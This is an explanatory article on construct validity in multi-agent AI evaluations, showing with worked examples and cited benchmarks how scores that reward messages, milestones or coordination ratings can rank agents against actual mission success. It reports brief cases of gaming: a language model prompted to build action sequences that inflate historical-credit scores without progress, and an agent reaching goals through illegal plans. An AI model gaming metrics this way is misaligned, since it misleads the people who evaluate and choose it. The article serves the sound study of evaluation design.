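# When a Leaderboard Measures Activity Instead of Mission Success: Construct Validity in Multi-Agent Evaluations

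## What a leaderboard score is supposed to measure

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their scores on a shared test, or benchmark. Many recent leaderboards rank agents, which are language models combined with software (tools, memory, standing instructions) that lets them carry out tasks over many steps. An agent can search the web, edit code or write to other agents. A multi-agent evaluation puts several agents into one setting, as teammates or rivals, and gives them a goal. Buyers use the resulting leaderboard to choose a product, and researchers use it to decide which methods work.

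A leaderboard can be consistent and still mislead. A team of agents may exchange hundreds of messages, pass most of the intermediate checkpoints and fail to do what its operator wanted. If the score increases with messages and checkpoints passed, the team will rank high, and probably rank high again when someone repeats the test. A score has construct validity, a term from psychological testing, if it measures the quality its readers think it measures.

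### From construct to rank

An evaluation's construct is the quality its designers want to measure, such as a team's ability to complete missions. Nobody can observe an ability directly, so designers get from the construct to a number through a series of steps, each resting on an inference that may be wrong. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents that do business and software work, is one example.

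The chain begins with tasks. The test set of *MAC-Bench* has 48 tasks, eight in each of six categories, and a reader who generalises from the score assumes that they resemble the missions the reader has in mind. The next link is the record the software keeps of each run. The reader assumes that this record contains everything that matters. If an agent deletes a customer's file and no log covers that folder, no later step can take the damage into account.

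A metric, a rule that turns recorded behaviour into a number, then scores each run. *MAC-Bench* applies two metrics to the final state of the environment. One is the fraction of a task's goals that the team achieved. The other is whether the team fully resolved the task, which also requires leaving intact whatever the task told it to preserve. The choice of metric can change which team ranks higher. Suppose two teams attempt ten missions with four goals each. Team A reaches three goals in every mission. Team B fully resolves five missions and reaches one goal in each of the other five. Team A ranks higher by average share of goals achieved, with 75% to Team B's 62.5%, but Team B ranks higher by missions fully resolved, with five to Team A's zero.

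A leaderboard averages each team's scores across tasks, which assumes that every task deserves the same weight, and then ranks the teams by their averages. A reader who takes the higher-ranked team to be the better one infers that the gap would survive another run and, less obviously, that it is due to the system named in the table. *MAC-Bench* runs each system with two different underlying models, so each score describes a pairing of system and model rather than the system alone.

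### Construct validity

A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term construct validity in the early 1950s, while working out what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained the reasoning behind it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* and defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. A test needs construct validation when no single outcome or agreed list of contents fully defines the attribute.

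In their worked example, a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The score can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety must consider other explanations, because it might equally measure academic ambition. The investigator therefore collects more data and finds that the score correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern fits anxiety and makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

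The same procedure works on a team of agents. A score labeled "teamwork" might count how often teammates share information. If teams with high scores complete more missions in one trial, teamwork could explain the result, but so could more capable models both writing more and succeeding more. An investigator would then look for teams that help distinguish these explanations, such as a talkative team that fails.

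Cronbach and Meehl also insisted that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", not a test itself. A message count may be a valid basis for estimating network load but a poor one for estimating mission success. Messick made this idea the centre of the theory in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), where he treated validity as a judgment about how well evidence and argument support a particular interpretation or use of a score. He allowed scores to describe groups and institutions as well as persons, so the framework can be applied to teams unchanged.

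Messick named two ways a score can go wrong: construct underrepresentation, where the assessment leaves out important parts of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons unrelated to it. A leaderboard that rewards activity can suffer from both, since it omits the outcome and adds differences in talkativeness. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is a source of irrelevant variance in a test of mathematical knowledge, but part of the broader construct of "mathematical power". Similarly, communication among agents belongs in a score for collaboration, but including it in a score for mission success has to be justified.

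He also asked that a score combine its parts the way they combine in reality. An average lets a strong result on one part make up for a weak result on another, but many missions do not work like that. A delivery team that never arrives has failed, however well it planned the route and loaded the van.

### The kinds of evidence

Messick (1987) argued in *Validity* that construct validity is the only type of validity, and that it requires several lines of evidence. Textbooks and benchmark papers still use separate names for these lines, and the names are useful.

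| Kind of validity | Question | Example with teams of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover the whole construct? | A rescue benchmark in which every radio works leaves out coordination under lost contact. |
| Convergent | Do different measures of the same construct agree? | Teams that do well on one coordination benchmark also do well on another with different tasks and scoring. |
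| Discriminant | Does the score stay apart from measures of other things? | A coordination score hardly changes with the number of words a team writes. |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with an independent record of the outcome that matters? | Higher-scoring teams delivered more parcels according to the warehouse's own stock records. |
| Predictive | Does the score forecast such an outcome later on? | Test scores in March forecast which teams complete their missions in live use in June. |

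Sources define "predictive validity" differently. Cronbach and Meehl treat it as one form of comparison with a criterion, in which the criterion comes later, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), an analysis of agent evaluation, does the same. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), which proposes to judge leaderboards by predictive validity, uses the term more narrowly for the correlation between agents' ranks on the tasks already used and their ranks on new ones. Requiring that correlation is sensible, but an activity measure could meet the requirement. If the new ranking uses the same metric, teams that send many messages on the first set of tasks will probably send many on the next.

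Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced the pairing of convergent with discriminant evidence in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method, and that scores can differ because of either. To separate the two, an investigator measures several traits by several methods and compares the correlations. In data on schoolchildren that they took from a 1934 study, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The word-association test was unreliable, which partly explains the low figure. Even so, the two measures that shared a method correlated far more strongly than the two that shared a trait.

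AI benchmarks show the same effect. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which pairs ranked the models alike. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they sorted formats into just two groups, scored by a language model or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the positive effect of concept disappeared. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. All the benchmarks use single-turn tasks, so the results apply to teams of agents only by analogy. Still, when one language model rates both a team's "communication" and its "planning", agreement between the ratings may likewise come from the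 rater.

Different lines of evidence can also conflict. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied a structural test and a predictive test to benchmarks meant to represent paid professional work, and the two tests led to opposite conclusions about the same benchmarks. It recommends that anyone who claims validity name the test behind the claim. For a leaderboard about missions, the most important test is to compare scores with mission outcomes, and a later section describes the procedure.

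### Reliability is a separate property

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Campbell and Fiske placed it on one scale with validity. Both are agreement between attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Rerunning the same agents on the same benchmark therefore tests only reliability, no matter how many runs there are.

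Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out what this means for current agent leaderboards, using 30,859 recorded runs from 22 benchmarks. Their coefficient divides the variation in scores into signal and noise:

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

Which score differences count as signal depends on what the leaderboard is meant to rank. On nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete systems, each a model with its scaffold (the software around it). It ranged from only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models alone, because some models gain more than others from a given scaffold. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10.

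Low reliability limits validity. Under the usual assumptions, a score cannot correlate with any outcome more strongly than the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.148 caps the correlation at about 0.38. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because both terms in the formula are variances of the score itself, and neither reflects mission success unless the score already records it. The reliability of message counts, for example, may approach 1 if some teams are always wordier than others. Messick described construct-irrelevant variance as "excess reliable variance" because it repeats as consistently as the variance the score is meant to capture.

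### Activity and mission success

An activity measure counts or rates what agents did, such as messages sent, actions taken, milestones reached or rounds survived. Mission success is whether the agents achieved the stated goal, judged by the final state of the world. Partial credit falls between the two, giving points for progress on a mission that may still fail.

Evaluations of interacting agents record far more data on the agents' activity than on whether they completed the mission. *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated online role-playing game, has tasks for 3 to 20 agents that last 25 to 55 rounds. If every agent acts once a round, the smallest run produces 75 actions and the largest 1,100. The number of messages can grow even faster because each agent can write to every other. Three agents have 6 one-way channels and 20 have 380, so if each channel carries one message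 a round, the largest run produces 20,900 direct messages but only one outcome.

This imbalance makes it tempting to score activity. With 48 tasks, one run of each and a true success rate of one half, the 95% margin around a measured success rate is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so many teams will look tied. An average over thousands of messages seems much more precise. Part of that precision is false, because messages from one run share the same task and the same early mistakes, so they are not independent observations. The remaining precision applies only to the volume of messages. Activity is also easier to score, because logs accumulate automatically, while a success rate requires someone to define success for each task and supply a verifier, meaning a program, person or model that decides whether the team achieved it.

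Activity measures help explain why a team succeeded or failed. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) extracts six of them from the log of a single agent's run, including the number of steps and the fraction of tool calls that the agent spends on checking its work. It interprets the step count together with the task outcome, because a short run may come from an efficient agent or from one that stopped too early. *AgentWorld* measures the fraction of actions that causally contributed to the outcome, as an index of collaboration. Activity measures become a problem when a leaderboard uses them as a proxy for success, which is harder to measure. The problem grows once developers tune their agents to the proxy, as Goodhart's law describes.

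### What a score estimates

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that a number estimates. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) applies the term to public agent leaderboards and distinguishes four estimands that a single column of scores can obscure.

The simplest thing a leaderboard score can measure is success on the observed tasks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix reported software bugs. It has 500 tasks from 12 code repositories, and its raw score is the fraction an agent resolves.

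A reader may care more about success on a target population, a mix of tasks that differs from the one in the benchmark. To estimate it, Huang computes an agent's success rate *p* in each group of tasks and weights each group by its share *π* in the target:

estimated success = Σ *π*(group) × *p*(agent, group)

When each repository gets equal weight, a submission built on Claude 4.5 Opus falls from 0.792 to 0.768, below one built on Doubao-Seed-Code, which falls from 0.788 to 0.780. Neither order is very reliable, because the 95% intervals around the two reweighted scores overlap almost entirely. Among the 45 pairs of top-ten submissions, Huang found 39 in which the data could not establish a winner by a margin of two percentage points. Only 5 pairs had a stable winner, and none did after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

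A leaderboard score may also measure success as judged by a weak verifier, an automatic check that stands in for expert judgment. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs of web agents, labeled by both experts and automatic checks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first by the experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first by the labels of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. GPT-4o-mini overstated the success rate by 7.9 points. A set of programmed checks understated it by 8.6 points and missed 42% of the runs that experts counted as successes.

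Finally, a score can estimate usefulness at a given cost. On tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service, Huang lowered each agent's success rate by a penalty for every dollar it spent per run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led until the penalty reached about 5.1 percentage points per dollar, when the cheaper o4-mini overtook it. These models are old now, but the ranking of newer models can also depend on the penalty chosen.

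All four quantities are versions of success. A leaderboard that averages messages or milestones instead estimates the expected amount of activity per mission, and that estimate can be accurate. Naming the estimated quantity in the column heading would let a buyer see the difference before choosing.

### How often designers justify their scores

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark designers address these issues. They started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out clearly unsuitable articles, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered 21 questions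 about each article. Two reviewers coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. About half of the definitions concerned contested notions (47.8% in the review's text, but slightly over half in its codebook, which lists 225 contested and 203 agreed). In 61.2% of cases, the phenomenon combined several abilities, as "agentic capabilities" would. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most of the rankings did not indicate which gaps might be due to chance.

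Just over half of the benchmarks (53.4%) came with some evidence that they measured what they claimed to. The standard was low, since the figure includes designers who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks in general and excluded those that companies released without peer review, so their percentages are not rates for multi-agent evaluations. The review item closest to criterion validity is about comparison with more realistic settings. 31.2% of benchmarks met it, but according to the codebook, 119 of these qualified because the benchmark itself was realistic. In 23 cases, the designers had compared their results with results from a more realistic setting.

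## How activity gets into a score

Designers usually add activity to a score to fix a real weakness of success rates, and rarely because they want to rank agents by how busy they are. But the ranking reflects activity more than success when activity points vary more from team to team than success points do.

### Why designers look beyond the success rate

A success rate doesn't record how far a team got in the missions it failed. Suppose a mission has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A team that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete 0.6% of its missions, and a team that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete 2.8%. If both attempt 48 missions, the weaker team will have no successes about three times in four, and the better team about one time in four, so a leaderboard will show both at zero about one time in five. The difference is easier to detect by counting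 the steps completed before the first failure, which average 1.5 for the weaker team and 2.3 for the better one.

Real scores also cluster near the bottom. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on simulated household chores, with teams of two to four agents. In chores where agents had to pass objects along via a shared surface, each of the five open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) completed fewer than 7% of the tasks, and two completed none. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test of coordination among agents, adds a partial score because binary success "can understate partial progress". It interprets the gap between partial score and success as performance that teams lose in reasoning over shared information, rather than in sharing it.

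Success rates also don't show how a team succeeded. A system can raise its success rate by starting more agents and letting them all try, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of ways to train teams of agents. The success rate alone can't distinguish this from better coordination. A team can also reach the goal by breaking the rules. In *CoCoBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 63.1% of its runs but kept to a legal plan in only 47.2%.

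A designer who wants to measure teamwork has reason to include coordination in the main score. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes a general shift in agent evaluation from measuring only outcomes towards using signals such as completed subgoals and the record of actions.

### Counts and milestones

The easiest way to add activity to a score is to count messages or actions. The count affects the ranking if agents earn points for it, but not if the designers only report it beside the success rate, as *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, does with tool calls.

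Developers sometimes award such points on purpose during training. Zhang describes the reward that the Chinese company Moonshot used for its Kimi K2.5 model, which can split a job among many sub-agents:

reward = task outcome + *λ*₁ × parallel work + *λ*₂ × sub-agents that finish

The two extra terms help a model that has not yet learned to delegate, because it would otherwise get no reward for trying. But they also reward it for starting sub-agents that do nothing useful. Moonshot therefore reduced both weights, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, to zero during training, so only the task outcome counted at the end. A leaderboard formula normally has no such schedule, so its activity terms count in full in the ranking.

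Milestones are intermediate states that designers expect an agent to reach on the way to the goal. They describe progress better than raw counts, but the designers must decide what happens when an agent reaches a milestone and then undoes the work. Under historical credit, the agent keeps the points. In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) measured how far this rule can inflate a score. They built 18 test tasks in which an agent edits records through a fixed set of tools, and they prompted a language model to write action sequences that would earn extra points without extra progress. Each sequence had to end with exactly the same goals satisfied as an honest partial attempt at the task.

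The language model found such a sequence for 15 of the 18 tasks. These sequences complete some further goals and then reverse them. On a scale from 0 to 1, historical credit scored them 0.252 higher than the honest attempts on average, and ten of them gained more than 0.10. Yang and colleagues also took 14 honest attempts and undid part of the finished work. Historical credit did not lower the score in any of the 14 cases, which follows from its definition.

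These figures come from deliberate attacks, so they do not measure how often agents behave this way unprompted. A team can also lose progress without any attack, for example when one agent shelves a box and a teammate who does not know why it is there takes it down again. The same experiment also supports giving partial credit. For the honest attempts, a pass-or-fail score differed from true progress by 0.540 on average, while a score based on the goals satisfied at the end matched it exactly.

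### Partial credit

Partial credit can be a simple fraction, like the share of goals achieved in *MAC-Bench*. In *WebArena-Pro*, a task with *n* requirements gets

*S* = (requirements passed) / *n*

and a requirement automatically fails if one of its prerequisites has failed. The benchmark reports *S* separately from the success rate, which only counts runs with *S* = 1, so partial credit cannot lift a failing agent in the success ranking. The gap between such numbers can be large. In *AgentWorld*, partial success was higher than full success for every model.

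*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, reports both an average reward with partial credit and the rate of full passes. Each model attempts 25 tasks eight times in each of two settings, and an attempt that fails a mandatory requirement receives zero reward. In the multi-turn setting, Opus had the highest full-pass rate under both language-model graders. But when Opus replaced Sol as the grader, Gemini moved ahead of Opus in average reward, 0.571 to 0.566. That gap is much too small to establish a winner. The disagreement between graders may arise because, in six of these tasks, partial credit depends entirely on criteria that remain after all the programmed checks have passed.

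### Ratings of coordination

Designers can also ask a language model to rate how well agents communicate. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested 15 models on a building game. Three director agents each see a different side of a target made of coloured blocks, and they instruct a fourth agent, the builder, which places the blocks. Language models grade the directors' private reasoning, how well they take account of what others know, and whether their messages give the builder enough to act on.

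Nath and colleagues also give a formal reason why good messages may not produce good teamwork. A message helps only if it contains information the builder has not already received from the other directors. If two directors describe the same corner block clearly and correctly, a judge could give each message full marks, although the second adds nothing. Across the 15 models, better individual communication did not guarantee successful collaboration.

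A coordination score does not need a language model as judge to come apart from success. *CoCoBench* computes its scores from the log of each run. In one group of tasks, several agents have to slice food with a single knife, and the score is

coordination = (1 − collisions / attempts to get the knife) × min(1, reference length / actual length)

where the reference length is the time a team with full information would need. Nothing in the formula requires the team to finish. A team that picks up the knife once, meets no competition and then stops would get the maximum of 1 without slicing anything. One model, Cosmos3-Nano-16B, scored 0.86 on these tasks and completed 1.7% of them.

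The designers warn that a high coordination score does not imply success, and they report the two scores side by side. Across all tasks, the two largely agree, with a rank correlation of 0.82 over the 11 models, calculated from the published averages. The main exception is Cosmos3-Nano-16B, which ranks third for coordination but eighth for success.

### Task and coordination scores in *MultiAgentBench*

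*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) combines milestones and ratings in one benchmark. In four of its six scenarios, the agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building a structure in the video game Minecraft, diagnosing a faulty database or writing software. In the other two, bargaining and the party game Werewolf, agents compete against each other.

A language model watches each run, decides when the team has reached a milestone and notes which agents contributed. An agent's key performance indicator, or KPI, is the number of milestones it contributed to divided by the number of all milestones. The team's KPI is the average over its agents:

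KPI = (1/*N*) × Σ (*n*ⱼ / *M*)

Here *N* is the number of agents, *M* is the number of milestones and *n*ⱼ is the number of milestones agent *j* contributed to. Suppose three agents reach all four milestones of a task. If only one agent contributes to each milestone, the contributions sum to four and the KPI is 4/12, or 0.33. If all three contribute to every milestone, the KPI is 1. The team makes the same progress in both cases, so the KPI measures participation as well as progress.

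Team size also affects the KPI. For research tasks, the instructions to the judging model limit the credit for each milestone to the two or three main contributors. If the model follows them, a team of seven cannot score above 3/7, or about 0.43, while a team of three can reach 1. Zhu and colleagues found that the KPI fell as they added agents to research teams, and they attributed this to the difficulty of collaborating in larger groups. The limit on credit would lower the KPI even if the larger teams worked as well as the smaller ones.

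The coordination score is the average of two ratings by a language model, one for communication and one for planning, each on a five-point scale. A team that never communicates gets 0 for communication. The language model receives the task results when it rates communication. When it rates planning, it receives the agents' profiles and plans but no separate record of results, although it is told to consider whether the planning led to progress. To check the ratings, human annotators scored 60 Werewolf runs from the same inputs. For each model evaluated, the average human and machine ratings differed by at most 0.61 points. This suggests that the machine rates teamwork roughly as people do, but it does not test whether highly rated teams win.

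The main results give a task score and a coordination score, both out of 100, for each of five models. The last column of this table gives the rank correlation between the two scores, calculated from those results.

| Scenario | Highest task score | Highest coordination score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | GPT-4o-mini (84.13) | Llama-3.3-70B (72.00) | −0.60 |
| Minecraft | GPT-4o-mini (33.60) | Llama-3.1-70B (75.00) | −0.50 |
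| Database | Llama-3.1-70B (53.00) | GPT-3.5-turbo (60.89) | −0.11 |
| Coding | GPT-4o-mini (65.10) | GPT-3.5-turbo (76.20) | −1.00 |
| Bargaining | GPT-4o-mini (74.47) | GPT-4o-mini (74.20) | 0.30 |
| Werewolf | Llama-3.3-70B (36.33) | Llama-3.3-70B (76.30) | 0.90 |

In coding, the coordination ranking is the exact reverse of the task ranking, so GPT-3.5-turbo has the best coordination score and the worst task score (55.50). In the database scenario, the model with the best task score has the worst coordination score (37.70). Zhu and colleagues call the coordination score a good indicator of the task score because one model leads on both in three scenarios, but their table shows this in only two. Correlations over five models are very imprecise, and in research and bargaining the task score is a language model's rating. The table therefore cannot establish that coordination and success generally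 conflict, but it does show that the coordination score is a poor substitute for the task score in the four scenarios where agents share a goal.

The most extreme case is Llama-3.1-70B in Minecraft, which has the highest coordination score, 75.00, but a task score of 0.21. The task score depends on the percentage of blocks the team places with the right type, position and orientation. The model's agents could discuss and plan the building, but they could not reliably place the blocks. Fewer than half of the commands the model wrote were executable, compared with about 80% for the other two Llama models and nearly 100% for the two GPT models.

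One of the task scores also includes partial credit. In Werewolf, villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. The task score averages the share of daily tasks completed, such as keeping a key villager alive until the evening, and the share of full games won. Llama-3.1-70B completed 36.4% of the daily tasks and won 3.2% of its games, for a task score of 19.8. GPT-3.5-turbo completed 22.2% and won 9.2%, for a score of 15.7. Llama-3.1-70B therefore ranks higher despite winning fewer games, which the task score alone doesn't show. The win rates are consistent with about three and eight wins in roughly 90 games each, so the difference in wins may be due to chance.

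A tally of actions can still track win rates. In the full games, villagers also collect points for events such as saving a teammate from an attack, voting for a werewolf or keeping the seer (a villager who can check other players' identities) alive for another day. Ranking six models by the difference between the villagers' points and the werewolves' points gives a similar order to ranking them by win rate, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This is probably because most of these events directly change who is still in the game.

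### A worked example

A reasonable-looking scoring formula can reverse a ranking, as in this invented competition. Four teams of agents control drones and vehicles that deliver medicine to a remote clinic. The organisers care about delivery, so they give it the largest award, 20 points. They also want to encourage communication and recognise progress, so they award 1 point for each message and 2 for each waypoint, a marked place where a team checks in. The table shows each team's averages per mission over many missions.

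| Team | Messages | Waypoints | Missions delivered | Activity points | Delivery points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 9 | 10% | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| C | 14 | 8 | 30% | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 60% | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 75% | 13 | 15 | 28 |

Team A earns 18 points for 18 messages, 18 for nine waypoints, and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for a delivery rate of 10%, for a total of 38. Team D earns 3 + 10 + 15 = 28 in the same categories. The leaderboard ranks the teams A, C, B, D, which is the exact reverse of their order by missions delivered (a rank correlation of −1).

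No team delivers every time, so the teams' delivery points range only from 2 to 15, a spread of 13. Their activity points range from 13 to 36, a spread of 23. Team A gains more over Team D by talking and checking in than it loses by failing to deliver, even though the organisers' arithmetic is correct and one delivery is worth as much as 20 messages.

### Effective weight

The weight written in a formula is the number of points a component earns for each unit, such as 20 for a delivery. It does not reveal how much that component affects the ranking. Its effective weight does, by giving the share of the differences between totals that the component produces:

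effective weight = Cov(component, total) / Var(total)

The variance, Var, measures how widely the totals spread around their average. The covariance, Cov, is positive if teams with more points from the component tend to have higher totals, and negative if they tend to have lower ones. Because the total is the sum of its components, the effective weights add up to 1.

In the medicine example, the average total is 33.5, and the teams in the order A, C, B, D differ from it by 4.5, 2.5, −1.5 and −5.5. The squares of these differences sum to 59. Activity points average 24.75, with differences of 11.25, 5.25, −4.75 and −11.75. Multiplying each team's two differences and adding the products gives 135.5. Delivery points average 8.75, and the same calculation gives −76.5. Dividing by the number of teams would turn these sums into covariances and a variance, but that number cancels out:

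activity: 135.5 / 59 ≈ 2.30

delivery: −76.5 / 59 ≈ −1.30

Activity has an effective weight of 2.30, with about 1.48 from messages and about 0.81 from waypoints. Delivery has a negative effective weight, meaning that teams with more delivery points tend to have lower totals. This is true even though delivery carries the largest award in the formula and a successful delivery always raises a team's total. Delivery points reduce the differences in total score that activity creates, but do not eliminate them.

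Effective weights depend on the teams being scored as well as on the formula. If all four teams had sent 50 messages, messages would have added 50 points to every total and had an effective weight of zero. With the actual four teams, the organisers would have to raise the delivery award above about 47 points for the leaderboard to match the order of success, and a different group of teams might need a different award. Developers seldom have a principled way to choose such numbers. In Zhang's survey, every training method that combined several kinds of reward used weights that its developers had tuned by hand.

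The same calculation can be applied to the data published by Zhu and colleagues. They report task and coordination scores separately, but a leaderboard could combine them into a single number by averaging them with equal weight. For coding, the five models would then score between 63.57 and 65.85, and GPT-3.5-turbo would rank first despite having the lowest task score. The effective weights would be about 1.35 for coordination and −0.35 for the task score. For Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B would rank third of five with almost no blocks in place.

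### How averaging alone can change ranks

A ranking can also depend on how a benchmark combines results from different tasks, even if the score doesn't include activity. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks in which coding agents try to make existing software run faster. Each agent works alone, and success is a measured speedup, so the effect of averaging is easy to isolate.

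One of these benchmarks, SWE-fficiency, has 498 tasks. For each, it divides the speedup that the agent achieved by the speedup of a reference solution, so that 1 means the agent matched the reference. It treats any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001, then takes the harmonic mean:

score = 498 / Σ (1 / ratio)

A task on which the agent matches the reference adds 1 to the sum, and a task at the minimum ratio adds 1,000. An agent that matches the reference on all 498 tasks scores 1. If it matches on 497 and gets the minimum ratio on the other, its score drops to 498 / 1,497, or about 0.33. Enormous speedups on other tasks cannot make up for this, because each can only reduce its task's contribution from 1 to nearly 0.

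Chen, Sun and colleagues calculated each task's share of the sum for eight submissions that used the same agent software, each with a different model. The ten worst tasks, about 2% of the benchmark, accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of each submission's sum. For the submission built on Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for 33.6%. Unlike effective weights, which measure how much each component contributes to the differences between submissions, these shares measure how much each task contributes to one submission's score.

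They then rescored the same results with the minimum ratio raised from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairwise comparisons reversed. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first place to third and GPT-5 from second to fifth, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first. The new ranking agreed more closely with the number of tasks on which each submission beat the reference (258 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 212 for Claude Opus 4.5).

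GSO, another benchmark of this kind, counts only the tasks on which an agent at least matches the reference. The official rankings of the eight submissions on GSO and SWE-fficiency have a rank correlation of 0.452. Applying GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results raises the correlation to 0.762, so the scoring rule explains part of the disagreement, and the tasks and results explain the rest. SWE-fficiency's heavy penalty for the worst results suits an operator who cannot tolerate a single severe slowdown, while GSO's count of tasks suits one who can discard bad changes and keep the good ones.

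## Why a ranking by the wrong quantity looks right

Readers tend to trust a leaderboard when its error bars are small and its order makes sense. A score that measures activity can easily meet both conditions, because neither depends on whether any mission succeeded.

### More runs, smaller error bars

The margin of error around an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, whatever the average measures. Running each team on 100 missions instead of 25 halves the error bars around both its success rate and its message count. In the medicine-delivery example, extra missions would only have made the organisers more confident in team A's first place.

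Psychometricians describe an observed score as a true score, the average over endless repetitions, plus random error. In this framework, as Hardy and colleagues note, reliability is the squared correlation between the observed score and the true one. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the measures correlate at

corr(X, Y) = corr(true X, true Y) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The correlation between true scores cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The cap of 0.38 given earlier was calculated for a score with a reliability of 0.148 and a perfectly reliable record of the outcome. If that record has a reliability of 0.8, the cap falls to 0.34.

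Repeating runs changes only the square-root term. Suppose teams' true activity and true success correlate at 0.3, and the record of success has a reliability of 0.8. If the activity score has a reliability of 0.5 with one run per team, averaging nine runs raises it to 0.9, and averaging 99 raises it to 0.99. The formula's upper limit on the correlation rises from 0.63 to 0.85 and 0.89, but the correlation an investigator would observe rises only from 0.19 to 0.25 and 0.27. Extra runs remove an obstacle to validity, but even a reliability of 0.99 is compatible with a true correlation of 0.3, zero or less.

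Reliability may also stop rising, because repetition averages out only the errors that differ between repetitions. For the web-browsing benchmark behind the 0.148 figure, Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by only 0.005, because more tasks don't change how well a model fits its scaffold.

Rankings can agree with each other more than with their target, as *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) shows. The paper uses an algorithm to pick small subsets of prompts that can stand in for a full benchmark. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, subsets picked from different random starting points ranked models almost identically, with an agreement of 0.972 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their rank correlation with the full benchmark was only 0.820. Someone who compared the subsets only with each other would not have seen that they matched the full benchmark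 less closely.

### General capability raises both activity and success

An activity score can also correlate strongly with success without measuring it, if capability is a common cause that raises both.

Suppose that, across a wide field of teams, activity and success each correlate at 0.9 with capability and have no other connection. With all three quantities scaled to a variance of 1:

activity = 0.9 × capability + other influences

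success = 0.9 × capability + separate other influences

Capability contributes 0.9² = 0.81 to the variance of each score, and other influences contribute the remaining 0.19. The correlation between activity and success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which many readers would take as good evidence that the activity score is valid.

A buyer, however, usually chooses among a few leading systems of similar capability. If the variance of capability among them is a tenth of its value in the wide field, the shared part shrinks from 0.81 to 0.081, while the other influences still contribute 0.19:

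correlation = 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.19) ≈ 0.30

Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. The table repeats the calculation for other fields. Its last column assumes the scores are normally distributed.

| Variance of capability in the field | Correlation of activity with success | Pairs in which the more active team also succeeds more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 74% |
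| 0.25 | 0.52 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 51% |

The same score that separates strong teams from weak ones is therefore only slightly better than chance at ranking two close rivals. A wide field can even hide the harm that activity does to the mission. Suppose that sending messages takes time away from the mission, so that the other influences on activity and success correlate at −0.5. The overall correlation between activity and success is still 0.72 in the wide field, but it falls to −0.05 among the leaders. Choosing the highest scorer adds a further bias, which the section on optimisation explains.

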